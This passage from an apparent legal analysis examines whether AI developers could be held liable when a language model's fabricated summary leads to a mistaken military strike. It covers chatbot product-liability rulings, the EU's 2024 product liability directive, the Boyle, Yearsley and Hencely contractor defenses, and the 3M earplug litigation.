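No court has yet ruled on a military model, so the closest decisions are about chatbots. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a Florida mother sued the maker of the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that strict product liability did not apply because software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 the judge let the claim proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025). The Free Speech Center reported that she was also "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected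 speech.

The families therefore have a better chance if they plead that the vendor built a tool that presents guesses as facts and conceals their sources. If they plead that the summary was false, they are complaining about content, as the mushroom pickers did.

*Garcia* is only an early ruling by one trial judge, and no higher court reviewed it because the parties settled in January 2026. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warned at the time that such intermediate wins could be "false hope" for plaintiffs. More rulings should come from San Francisco, where a state court is handling 12 ChatGPT cases together, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). At least five of them concern deaths.

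The families could also win a negligence claim, which does not require the software to be a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, even though the court had declined to extend product liability to social media.

### Strangers, components and expert buyers

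A vendor would have a weak defense if it argued only that it owed no duty of care to people on another continent who never used its software. In MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co. (1916), American courts abandoned the idea that manufacturers owe care only to their customers, and in 1969 California extended strict product liability to bystanders. A company that sells software to help choose bombing targets can easily foresee that an error may kill people nearby.

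Even so, judges sometimes refuse to recognize a duty for policy reasons, and many would hesitate to let civilians in a war zone sue over military equipment. Chatbot litigation may soon clarify part of the duty question. In two cases, the families of a man who killed his mother and then himself blame ChatGPT for feeding his delusions, and one of the suits is on behalf of the mother's estate. A federal court refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the suit before it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling does not establish that OpenAI owed the mother a duty, but her estate's claim raises that question directly because she was not the user.

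A developer can also argue that it supplied only a component. Under the usual rule, the maker of a sound component is not liable merely because someone else built it into a dangerous product. But the maker is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. In *Garcia*, the judge let the mother pursue claims against Google over its alleged role in developing the technology behind the app.

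The defense looks weak in the running example because the model invented the command post. It would be much stronger if the integrator's software had split the reports into fragments and given the model a passage about a different building. Engineers might have to rerun the system on the original documents to find out which happened.

The vendor's best reply to the failure-to-warn claim is that the military is an expert user. In California a supplier need not warn expert users about dangers they already know or should know, and it can sometimes rely on an expert buyer to pass warnings on. The Pentagon knows that language models produce false statements. It may not know how often this model does so when summarizing long reports in Persian, and the developer could well be the only expert on that. The reply also does little against a claim that the design was defective, because the people in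 the building had no way to protect themselves, however much the Pentagon knew.

All of this assumes that federal law allows state tort claims against military contractors, a question the Supreme Court addressed in *Hencely* in 2026.

### The European Union

Directive 2024/2853, the European Union's new product liability law, expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems. It applies to products placed on the EU market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that does not mention software. The new directive's preamble excludes information as such, for example the contents of an e-book, so European courts may still have to distinguish an AI system's bad answers from defects in its design.

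Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but they do not have to prove carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The vendor's liability to the victims does not shrink when someone else also contributed to the harm, so in the running example the vendor could not pay less by blaming the analyst. No contract can exclude or limit what the vendor owes the victims.

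The directive contains no exception for military products. The EU's lawmakers could have included one, as they did a few months earlier in the AI Act, which excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A targeting system sold to the Dutch or German armed forces from mid-December would therefore most likely be covered. A vendor might object that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and no court has yet ruled on that objection.

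The directive covers products supplied on the EU market, so it would not cover a system sold only to the Pentagon. It should not matter much that the developer also sells a chatbot in Paris, because the families' claim concerns the system the Pentagon bought.

Victims from outside Europe may also be able to sue under European law. If a product was never on sale in the victims' own country, the EU's choice-of-law rules generally apply the law of the country where the buyer acquired it. If the Dutch defense ministry bought a targeting system in the Netherlands and used it in a strike like the one on Hawija, the Iraqi families could argue that Dutch law applies, including the new rules. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument from bystanders, who did not acquire the system themselves. If it did, and the developer was American, the families could also sue the company that imported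 the system into the EU.

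## The contractor defenses and the 2026 ruling that narrowed them

A family with a strong tort claim can still lose if federal law protects the vendor. Judges rather than Congress created the main protections for military contractors, beginning with a 1940 case about a riverbank. From 2009, some appeals courts expanded these protections to block most lawsuits over contractors' work in a war zone. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Hencely* in April 2026, and to be protected, a vendor now has to connect its actions to a decision the military itself made.

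### Doing what the government authorized

The oldest protection comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co* (1940). A company building dikes in the Missouri River for the federal government used boats to wear away the bank, and 95 acres of private land washed away. The landowners won a judgment, but an appeals court reversed it and the Supreme Court affirmed the reversal. Under the ruling, a contractor is not liable for carrying out work that the government validly authorized and that Congress had the power to authorize. A contractor loses this protection if it exceeds its authority or if the government had no power to grant that authority.

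The justices pointed out that the landowners could still sue the United States for the value of their land, because the government had in effect taken it. Families of people killed by a strike abroad have no comparable claim, so *Yearsley* is harsher on them. But the Supreme Court does not mention another remedy when it states the rule today.

*Yearsley* does not protect a contractor that ignores its instructions. The marketing firm Campbell-Ewald had a contract to text Navy recruiting messages to people who had agreed to receive them (Inside Government Contracts, 2016). Jose Gomez, who had not agreed, received the texts and sued. In Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez (2016), the Supreme Court refused to let the firm share the government's immunity because it had allegedly disobeyed the Navy's instructions.

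In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, immigration detainees accused the company that ran their detention center of forced labor. On February 25, 2026, the Supreme Court held that *Yearsley* provides only a defense to liability, and that a contractor cannot immediately appeal a ruling that rejects it, according to Mealey's *U.S. High Court* (2026), a legal news report. The name lawyers often use for this protection, "*Yearsley* immunity", is therefore misleading. True immunity protects a defendant from trial as well as damages, so a defendant who is denied it can usually appeal at once.

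The ruling could change how these cases end. A contractor that loses on *Yearsley* may now have to go through discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions, and perhaps a trial before a higher court reviews the issue. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 1*, an article from the law firm Wiley, suggests that contractors may want to reconsider how they price the risk. For the families in the running example, discovery is the most likely way to see the developer's test results, and a developer that would rather not disclose them has a reason to settle. A trial judge can still permit an early appeal on an important legal question if the contractor asks for one.

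### The helicopter hatch

In 1983, David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia Beach during a training exercise but could not get out of the helicopter and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was useless under water because it opened outward against the pressure, and that other equipment blocked the handle. A jury awarded the father $725,000.

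No federal statute protected Sikorsky from this claim, but in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that federal law can displace state tort law even without a statute. Justice Scalia reasoned that the federal government has a special interest in how it buys equipment. If manufacturers expect lawsuits over a design that the government ordered, they will either refuse to build it or charge more for it. Even so, state law gives way only when it significantly conflicts with federal policy.

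Scalia explained what counts as a conflict by imagining that the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only the cooling capacity. If state law requires a safety feature, the manufacturer can add it and still fulfill the contract, so an injured person can sue. But if Sikorsky's contract called for a hatch that opened outward, installing the hatch that Virginia law allegedly required would have broken the contract. In another of Scalia's examples, a purchasing officer orders ordinary helicopters by model number. Their hatches may happen to open outward, but the officer never chose that feature, so the manufacturer cannot claim that the government wanted it.

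Scalia borrowed from the discretionary-function exception, which protects the government's own policy choices from tort suits, to decide which choices deserve protection. Designing military equipment often involves trading safety against effectiveness in combat. A jury that holds the manufacturer liable second-guesses that tradeoff, and the government pays for it because contractors raise their prices to cover damages or insurance. Scalia thought it made little sense to protect the government when it builds a helicopter itself but not when it pays someone else to build it.

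The appeals court had instead based the defense on the *Feres* rule against suits by injured soldiers. Scalia rejected that basis because *Feres* would protect the maker of any ordinary product that hurt a soldier, but would not protect a fighter plane manufacturer from a civilian's suit over engine noise. Because the *Boyle* defense does not rest on *Feres*, a contractor can use it against civilians as well as soldiers.

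A manufacturer has to satisfy three conditions to avoid liability for a design defect in military equipment:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The manufacturer warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that it knew of and the government did not.

The conditions about specifications ensure that an official considered the disputed feature. The Court added the duty to warn because a manufacturer might otherwise have an incentive to hide a danger, since disclosing it could lose it the contract and hiding it would bring no liability.

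The manufacturer can write the specifications itself, as long as the government approves them. Boyle's father had proposed a stricter rule that would have protected a manufacturer if it had played little part in the design. Otherwise, the rule would have protected it only if it had told the government about the risks and any safer alternatives it could reasonably have known about, and officials had clearly chosen to go ahead. Scalia worried that this rule would discourage companies from contributing their expertise. He also held that a jury normally decides whether the facts satisfy the defense's conditions, and he sent the case back because the appeals court might have decided the facts itself.

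Four justices dissented. Justice Brennan, writing for three of them, feared that the approval might be no more than "a rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, a manufacturer could escape liability for an obvious and easily fixed defect because it had missed the defect too. He pointed out that Congress had repeatedly considered bills to protect contractors and passed none. He also distinguished *Yearsley*, because the dike builder had followed the government's plans while Sikorsky had drawn up its own.

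Brennan's dissent, as published in the U.S. Supreme Court's report, also disputed the argument about cost. Tort law is supposed to make companies prevent injuries whenever prevention costs less than the harm. A manufacturer that faced lawsuits would build safer helicopters, and the government would lose fewer pilots, so liability might save the government money overall. This argument is good when the victims are American soldiers, whose deaths cost the government a great deal, but weaker when they are foreign civilians, because the government can pay their families little or nothing.

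In a separate dissent, Justice Stevens argued that Congress was better placed to balance the efficiency of military purchasing against the rights of injured people.

### Battlefield preemption

*Boyle* requires a contractor to identify a specific government decision. In *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dropped that requirement for many contractors in war zones.

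The case came from Abu Ghraib but was separate from the Virginia lawsuit that ended in 2026. Former Iraqi detainees and the widows of other detainees sued CACI, which supplied interrogators, and Titan, which supplied interpreters. They alleged beatings, electric shocks, rape and dog attacks. The trial judge dismissed the claims against Titan because its interpreters worked under the military's exclusive control, as "soldiers in all but name". He let the claims against CACI continue because its interrogators also answered to company managers. The appeals court dismissed both sets of claims by two votes to one.

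Judge Silberman, joined by future Supreme Court Justice Brett Kavanaugh, followed *Boyle* in using the Federal Tort Claims Act as a guide, but relied on the Act's combatant-activities exception. He took the exception's purpose to be "the elimination of tort from the battlefield". He reasoned that tort law exists to deter risky behavior, compensate victims and punish wrongdoers, and that these aims are out of place in combat, where everyone takes risks. He therefore concluded that applying tort law at all conflicted with federal policy, even if the contractor could easily have obeyed both its contract and state law. He called this "battle-field preemption".

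Under his rule, courts had to dismiss a wartime claim against a service contractor if the contractor was integrated into combatant activities, the military kept command authority over those activities, and the claim arose from the contractor's part in them. The contractor did not have to show that anyone in the military had ordered or approved what it did.

Silberman also had practical reasons. He expected such lawsuits to force soldiers into long depositions and become arguments between the contractor and the military over who was to blame. He also thought the trial judge's test would punish companies for having employees report abuse to their managers. He noted that the government could prosecute contractors or penalize them under their contracts, while victims could seek payment under the Foreign Claims Act. These alternatives had achieved little at Abu Ghraib, where the government had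 not charged any of the contractors' employees or pursued either company for breach of contract, and the one payment Silberman mentioned was $5,000.

Silberman's rule would not have protected a contractor if the contract stated the result the military wanted and left the method to the contractor, because he accepted that the military does not command that kind of work. This limit could have mattered to software companies.

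Judge Garland dissented. Silberman had relied on a statute that preserves the government's immunity, but the same statute excludes contractors from its definition of a federal agency. Garland wrote that Congress could have protected contractors if it had wanted to, as it had for some companies involved in intercepting drug flights.

He also argued that *Boyle* supported the opposite conclusion. The government had contracted for interrogators and interpreters, much as it might order an air conditioner, and nobody claimed that it had told them to abuse prisoners. The companies could have fulfilled their contracts without violating tort law. Garland distinguished *Koohi*, in which an appeals court had protected the makers of a ship's air-defense system, because the Navy's own sailors had fired the weapon.

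Garland's best argument was that the majority's reasoning had no obvious limit. If contractors could use the exception for combat, they could presumably also use the exception for claims arising in a foreign country, and then nobody could sue a contractor over anything that happened abroad. He also noted that contractors had ended up with more protection than soldiers. When someone sues a soldier, the Attorney General has to certify that the soldier was acting within the scope of the job before the government takes over as defendant, but no official had made any such certification for CACI or Titan.

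The Fourth Circuit nevertheless adopted the *Saleh* test in 2014, extending a doctrine that began with interrogation to waste disposal. The case concerned open-air pits in which the contractor KBR burned waste at bases in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The Second Circuit, based in New York, took a narrower approach in Badilla v. Midwest Air Traffic Control Service (2021). The case arose from a cargo plane crash near Kabul, and the defendant had supplied the air traffic controllers. The judges held that state law gives way only if the contractor's action "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision" and state law would conflict with that decision. A contractor's chances of defeating a claim now depended heavily on where the victim sued.

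### The bombing at Bagram

*Hencely* reached the Supreme Court through the Fourth Circuit. In 2016 the American military required contractors at Bagram Airfield, its largest base in Afghanistan, to hire as many Afghans as possible under a program, Afghan First, meant to support the local economy and government. The military screened Ahmad Nayeb, learned that he had been involved with the Taliban, and approved him anyway. A subcontractor of the engineering company Fluor hired him to work in a vehicle yard.

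On Veterans Day, Nayeb, wearing a suicide vest, walked toward a five-kilometer race on the base. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, stopped and tried to question him, Nayeb set off the bomb, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army concluded that Hencely had probably prevented a much greater tragedy.

The Army's investigators found Fluor primarily responsible. Its supervisors did not clearly understand who was supposed to be watching Nayeb. He slept on the job and left his work area without a reason, but Fluor did not discipline him adequately. It also let him check out tools he did not need for his work, and he used them to build the bomb on the base. Under the base's rules, Fluor had to escort workers like Nayeb and keep them in constant view whenever they left their work sites. It relied instead on a sign-out system that another Afghan employee ran. On the day of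 the attack, nobody noticed for nearly an hour that Nayeb was missing.

Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law for negligence in supervising Nayeb, keeping him employed and giving him tools. The Fourth Circuit ruled that its version of the *Saleh* test barred the suit, whether or not Fluor had violated the military's instructions.

On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that result by six votes to three. Justice Thomas wrote the opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined him. The Court held that federal law does not displace state tort claims over contractor conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorized.

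Thomas began by noting that nothing in the Constitution or any statute bars people from suing military contractors over events in a war zone. *Boyle* did not protect Fluor either, because it covers a contractor only when the government directed the conduct the lawsuit is about. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised, and the Army had concluded that doing so broke Fluor's duties to the government. Fluor could have followed both the Army's instructions and South Carolina law. Thomas took the air conditioner comparison from Garland's dissent in *Saleh*.

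Thomas then rejected the idea that tort law conflicts with federal policy whenever a claim arises from combat. The combatant-activities exception protects the government's own decisions, so a contractor could at most rely on a similar federal interest in protecting those decisions from state law. He used the *Badilla* test of whether the challenged action was really the military's own. The Fourth Circuit had not considered this, and had even found that a court could resolve Hencely's claims without judging whether the military had acted reasonably.

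Fluor and the federal government also argued that the Constitution bars these suits because it gives Congress and the president the power to wage war. Thomas responded with earlier Supreme Court cases. In 1804 the Court held a Navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship, although he was following orders, because the orders went beyond what Congress had allowed. In 1852 it upheld a judgment against an Army colonel who had seized a merchant's goods during the war with Mexico. During the Second World War, it let Pennsylvania apply its milk prices to a company that supplied soldiers on a base. The Pentagon itself had warned contractors in 2008 not to expect the government's sovereignty to shield them from liability for their own actions.

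The ruling did not settle whether Fluor was negligent. The justices assumed, as the Fourth Circuit had, that Fluor's conduct was unauthorized. They sent the case back, and Fluor can still defend itself at trial.

### Justice Alito's dissent

Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, would have ended the case. "War is the exclusive domain of the Federal Government," he wrote. The Constitution gives war powers to Congress and the president and forbids states from engaging in war unless invaded or in imminent danger. In his view, a state cannot regain a role in war through its tort law.

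Alito argued that Fluor's defense required neither a statute nor a direct conflict between state and federal requirements. In McCulloch v. Maryland (1819), the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a federal bank, although no federal law prohibited the tax and the bank could have paid it. The Court inferred the rule from the structure of the Constitution. In 2000, the Court struck down a state law restricting government purchases from companies that did business with Burma, although companies could have complied with both that law and the federal sanctions. Alito reasoned that if states cannot interfere with foreign policy in this way, they certainly cannot interfere with the conduct of a war.

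He thought Hencely's lawsuit would do that. The Taliban and other insurgents had attacked Bagram for years. Commanders knew hiring Afghans there was risky, but they judged the jobs would help stabilize the country and bring former Taliban members back into society. They knew about Nayeb's past when they approved him. Fluor had said it would blame the military at trial, so its lawyers were likely to attack the decision to let him onto the base and the later reviews that let him stay. A jury in South Carolina could end up deciding whether American commanders had balanced security and strategy correctly.

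Such a trial would also burden the military. Lawyers could question commanders under oath and demand sensitive documents about threats to the base. Soldiers could cross-examine their superiors. Contractors in combat might hesitate over an order while considering what a jury would think of it years later. And because nobody can sue the military, South Carolina's rules might make Fluor pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the military shared the blame.

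The court might have to apply Afghan law, since South Carolina usually applies the law of the place where the injury happened. Afghanistan's civil code has 2,416 articles but very little on torts, and it directs judges to an Islamic legal tradition for questions it does not cover. Alito thought regulating an American base under foreign law would be even worse than regulating it under state law.

Alito also gave little weight to the fact that the Federal Tort Claims Act leaves out contractors. The act deals with the government's immunity, so he saw no reason to expect it to set rules for companies that have none. He thought the old cases about the captain and the colonel did not help Hencely either, because the courts in those cases applied federal rules, not state law. He left open whether Hencely might have a claim against Fluor under federal tort law.

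Thomas replied that if the Constitution barred tort suits over war, it would have barred the old cases too, whichever rules the courts applied. As for Afghan law, he noted that both sides had relied on South Carolina law instead. He also disagreed that a court would have to judge the military's choices, citing the Fourth Circuit's finding that it would not. He wrote that Congress might have good reason to act because the events happened in a war zone overseas, but that this did not allow judges to bar every such suit on their own authority.

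The majority has the better legal argument, because the dissent would let judges create a broad protection that Congress has never enacted. But Alito's prediction about the trial is convincing, and it applies even more strongly to a mistaken airstrike. A jury could decide whether Fluor supervised a worker properly without saying much about strategy, but it would find it much harder to decide whether an AI summary caused 100 deaths without examining why an analyst accepted the summary and a commander ordered the strike.

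### What the ruling leaves open

*Hencely* concerned a contractor that had allegedly broken the military's rules. The ruling gives less guidance to the many vendors that will say they did what the military asked. A contractor should be protected if an official ordered the disputed conduct, but the air-conditioner example suggests that it is not protected if the government was silent about it. The difficult cases fall in between, such as when officials knew about a practice and never objected.

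The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* argues that the military must to some degree have known and approved of how Fluor followed the base's rules, but officials do not necessarily approve everything they know about. It also argues that Thomas misread *Boyle*, which protects a contractor whose specifications the government has merely reviewed and approved. The firm represents contractors, but it has a point about *Boyle*, because the Court did not overrule that decision and the three conditions still require approval, not an order.

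Miller & Chevalier advises contractors to create records showing that the government accepted their methods. Vendors will probably take this advice, but it may not always help them. The records would also document what a vendor told officials, and families could use them to show that the vendor left out a danger it knew about.

The justices also did not decide how much it matters whether a contractor sells goods or services. Thomas observed that *Boyle* involved buying equipment and Fluor's contract involved performing work, but he did not base the decision on that difference. The D.C. Circuit had considered it irrelevant in *Saleh*, while the Pentagon said in 2008 that *Boyle* does not protect contractors that sell services. AI companies often sell both, because they deliver a model and then update, host or adapt it for the customer. The distinction may matter less than it seems, since the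 vendor must point to a government decision under either *Boyle* or *Yearsley*.

The combatant-activities exception may not protect contractors at all. Thomas applied the *Badilla* test only after "assuming" that the federal interest in combat decisions can displace state law. A later court could reject that assumption, leaving contractors with only *Boyle*, *Yearsley* and whatever protection Congress enacts.

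Contractors also have defenses that *Hencely* did not affect. One is the state secrets privilege, which can keep essential evidence out of court. Another is the political question doctrine, under which judges refuse to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, or for which no legal standards exist. *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, an older report by the Congressional Research Service, found that courts disagreed about whether this doctrine bars suits against contractors, partly because the contracts differed.

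Miller & Chevalier sees Alito's dissent as a roadmap for these defenses, and an AI vendor could use it that way. It would argue that a jury cannot assess the vendor's responsibility for a strike without judging the commander's. The argument would be strongest in a state where each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, because the jury would then have to measure the military's share. The vendor could therefore lose on preemption and still have the case dismissed for much the same reason Alito gave.

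### What Congress could do

Congress can change any of this by statute, and in August 2026 the Congressional Research Service set out the options. Congress could do nothing and let the courts develop the law, starting with those in Washington and Philadelphia, whose earlier tests *Hencely* also overturned. Or it could protect contractors in combat, either broadly or only in certain situations. It could even extend that protection to contractors that break their contracts, which would reverse *Hencely*.

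Congress could instead write the ruling into law, so that a contractor that breaches its contract has no protection. It could go further and protect only contractors that followed specific commands, not those that used their own judgment about how to do the work. Or it could declare that the combatant-activities exception never protects contractors.

The Congressional Research Service cites the law on atomic weapons testing as an example of a statute that protects contractors. That law redirects lawsuits from the contractor to the federal government, which works tolerably well if the victim can win against the government. A similar law for AI vendors would leave the families in the running example with nothing, because the foreign-country exception would bar their claim against the government. To protect vendors and still compensate victims, Congress would also have to let foreign families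 recover from the government or create a fund to pay them.

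## Applying the contractor defenses to a commercial model

No court has decided whether *Boyle* or *Yearsley* protects the developer of a language model. The result will probably depend on why the summary was wrong. A U.S. District Court in California explained that the defendant carries the burden of proof and that the *Boyle* defense amounts to claiming "the Government made me do it". A company that developed its model for hospitals and banks starts with a weak case for that defense.

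### The Combat Arms earplugs

The closest precedent is the litigation over an earplug that Aearo sold to the US military from 1999 to 2015. 3M bought Aearo during that period. One end of the plug blocked steady noise, and the other muffled gunfire while letting the wearer hear speech. Service members with damaged hearing later sued, alleging that the plug was too short to fit deeply in some ears and could loosen without the wearer noticing.

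Judge Casey Rodgers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida rejected the contractor defense for every claim in *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation* in July 2020. Aearo had combined its own commercial eartip with a filter from a French-German research institute. At a 1997 meeting, Army official Doug Ohlin said the Army would want a two-ended plug. Aearo designed one by itself and sent 25 samples. About a year later, Ohlin told the company the plug was too long for the Army's carrying case and stuck out too far for its helmet. Aearo shortened the plug, and Ohlin found the new samples acceptable. The company had nearly 30 pages of design descriptions and drawings but never showed them to the Army.

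Rodgers gave two reasons for her ruling, each sufficient on its own. One was that Aearo had no government contract covering the design. The Army placed its first order after Aearo had finished the plug, and there was no formal supply contract until 2006. In her view, *Boyle* protects companies that do the government's work under a contract, and Aearo had designed the plug hoping the government would buy it.

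The other reason was that the Army had never approved reasonably precise specifications. Ohlin told Aearo what the plug had to fit, but Aearo chose among several ways to shorten it. Rodgers wrote that Ohlin had at most "rubber stamped" the new samples. She added that perhaps the Army should have looked more closely, but its failure to do so did not protect Aearo.

3M challenged the legal basis of the ruling on appeal, according to Lawsuit Information Center's *3M's Appeal of the First Earplug Bellwether Verdict*, but it settled before an appeals court decided the question. Claims Journal (2023) reported that the litigation was by then the largest mass tort in US history and that 3M had failed to move it into bankruptcy court. 3M (2023) did not admit liability and maintained that the plugs were safe when used properly. It agreed to pay up to $6 billion by 2029, and more than 249,000 claimants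 had registered by March 2024, according to 3M's *As of final registration date, participation level exceeds 99%* (2024). That averages at most about $24,000 each before legal fees.

The settlement shows how expensive losing this defense can be when a product may have injured hundreds of thousands of Americans, though it does not show that Rodgers was right. A vendor facing claims from the families of 100 foreigners has much less financial risk.

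Several AI developers are better placed than Aearo in one respect, because they have large contracts with the Pentagon. But a contract helps only if it covers the model's design, which an ordinary commercial license does not. Other developers have no direct contract. According to an article in Lawfare, a company whose model sits inside another contractor's platform has different rights from one that deals with the Pentagon directly. Courts generally let subcontractors use the *Boyle* defense, so it may still be available to a developer without a direct contract. The developer would find it much harder to show that an official approved precise specifications.

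### What a buyer can specify

The phrase "reasonably precise specifications" suits a helicopter hatch because someone draws the hatch and someone else can approve the drawing. A language model's behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Nobody chooses these numbers individually or can reliably identify which ones produced a false reference to a "command post". The Pentagon can specify a task, such as summarizing reports in Persian, and a required score, such as no invented facts in 98 percent of summaries. These requirements correspond to the cooling capacity in Justice Scalia's air conditioner example.

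Koesters and Lemons argue in *The Dual-Use AI Boom* that AI makes each part of the *Boyle* test harder to satisfy, partly because specifications for AI tend to describe functions rather than technical details. Other new technology has the same problem. In *Has the law of products liability kept up*, Skubisz-Gonzalez discusses an augmented-reality headset that the Army ordered from Microsoft. The Army judged the headset by whether soldiers accepted it, but the product description contained no measure of acceptance. Skubisz-Gonzalez doubts that anyone could have written precise specifications for the headset.

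People do make some design decisions about a model, though, and officials can approve them. A contract could require the model to cite a passage for every claim, or to write "not stated" when the reports do not answer a question. It could also set the standing instructions that the model receives with each request. If the families challenged one of these features and an official had reviewed it, *Boyle* would apply much as it did to the hatch. The defense would then cover these written requirements and instructions, but not most of what the model learned in training, including any tendency to invent facts.

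### Whether approving test results approves a design

Vendors will answer that the Pentagon tested the model and accepted it. The cases that Rodgers collected give this argument some support. In Brinson v. Raytheon, the manufacturer of an Air Force training plane had designed and patented a rudder device without government help. Air Force engineers reviewed the drawings, and when they later learned that some rods in the device were bending, the Air Force ordered new rods of the same design. An appeals court treated this as approval. In Getz v. Boeing, the Army's testing helped show that it had approved an aircraft's design.

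But Rodgers found that officials in similar cases had always received detailed descriptions of the design. By that standard, accepting a model because of its test scores looks like Ohlin accepting the samples.

A vendor could reasonably reply that test results are the most informative description available, because a reviewer learns almost nothing from reading a model's weights. A court that insisted on the equivalent of engineering drawings might deny the defense to vendors of any trained model, however carefully the Pentagon had examined the model.

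It would make more sense for the defense to depend on what the tests revealed. Suppose they showed that one summary in 50 contained an invented fact, and a senior official accepted that rate because the alternative was too slow. The official gave up some safety for military effectiveness, which is the kind of choice *Boyle* protects. If the tests measured only how fast and how fluently the model wrote, nobody considered invented facts, so there is no decision to protect.

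Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, write that developers mostly test models in controlled conditions, which reveals little about how officers will use them under pressure. They want militaries to test the whole system, including the data, the screen, the operators and the pace of work. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon lacks the capacity to check independently what its AI vendors deliver. If so, the families could plausibly call the Pentagon's approval a rubber stamp.

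The vendor must also prove that the product conformed to the specifications. This was the only *Boyle* condition in dispute in *Bailey v. McDonnell Douglas* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, 1993). The condition is awkward to apply to AI because the contract may tolerate some errors. If it requires every summary to be accurate, the false summary breaches it. If it allows errors in 2 percent of summaries, the false one may be permitted, but the vendor must show that the actual error rate was no higher than that.

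A small test gives only a rough estimate of a model's error rate. Two errors in 100 summaries are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2 to 7 percent. The military may also have tested an older version of the model than the one it used. Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* notes that traditional weapons reviews dealt with software whose behavior stayed fixed once a weapon was in use, while vendors can update a hosted model at any time.

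### Products, services and engineers on site

Unlike a helicopter manufacturer, which delivers the helicopter, an AI developer may keep the model and run it for the customer. Under the agreement described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the model stays in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates its own safety filters, and engineers with security clearances help the government use the model. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes an early argument that AI is better seen as a service than as a product, though the scholar who made it thought the law was unclear.

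A hosted model with engineers on site is both a product and a service, so courts could reasonably decide which kind of claim applies by looking at what went wrong. The families would have a product claim if the model fabricated information, and a negligence claim over the service if an on-site engineer gave it a careless instruction.

The label affects what the families must prove more than it affects the vendor's defenses. In *Hudgens v. Bell Helicopters* (2003), an appeals court applied *Boyle* to a maintenance contract because the Army had specified the procedures in its manuals.

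Engineers on site can help a vendor show that the government made a decision. Courts have accepted a "continuous back and forth" over a design as evidence that officials approved it, and engineers who meet officials every week could provide much of that evidence. But the engineers will also see the model make mistakes, and the vendor would then find it hard to deny knowing about them.

### Warnings

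A general statement that models make mistakes does little to support the *Boyle* defense, because the Pentagon already knows this. If the developer's own tests showed that this model invents facts three times as often when the reports are long, the developer has to disclose that result.

Four months after it began supplying the Army, Aearo realized that it had never measured how much noise its earplug blocked. Its tests showed that the plug was too short for some ears and could loosen unnoticed. Aearo recorded this in an internal report in 2000 but never gave the report to the Army. The report came to light in 2014 through a competitor's lawsuit. Judge Rodgers did not need to decide whether failing to disclose the problem defeated the defense, because 3M had already lost on the specifications.

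The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that contracts scheduled the leading AI developers to provide "risk forecasting" about dangers their own products might pose, so they may have promised the Pentagon more than a general warning. A developer that left a known problem out of its forecast could lose the *Boyle* defense and might also breach its contract.

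The families could also sue over the missing warning. In Florida, Georgia and Alabama, federal courts block such a claim only if the government contract prohibited the warning or required something that conflicts with state law. Some courts elsewhere also block it if officials understood and approved the company's warnings. 3M failed both tests. It argued that Ohlin had told Aearo to leave instructions out of bulk boxes because military hearing specialists would train each wearer. Rodgers replied that Aearo could still have put warnings on the outside of the boxes. An AI vendor will seldom have a better excuse, because the Pentagon has little reason to forbid a developer to warn it about errors.

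A specific public warning is stronger evidence of disclosure. During its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, Anthropic said that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) describes this as a contractor telling its customer that a technology was not fit for a purpose. If the Pentagon had then let the model select and attack targets by itself, Anthropic would have had strong evidence that it had disclosed the danger.

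The warning would help the company much less in the running example, because a person approved the strike and the warning does not cover summaries. The families could even use it to argue that the company knew its models were unreliable and supplied one for targeting anyway.

Either side can use developers' system cards, the reports they publish about a model's tests and risks. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* suggests that a company that builds an app on a model may be at fault if the card showed that the model was wrong for the job. A developer could make that argument against an integrator if its card disclosed the weakness.

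### A stock model invents the command post

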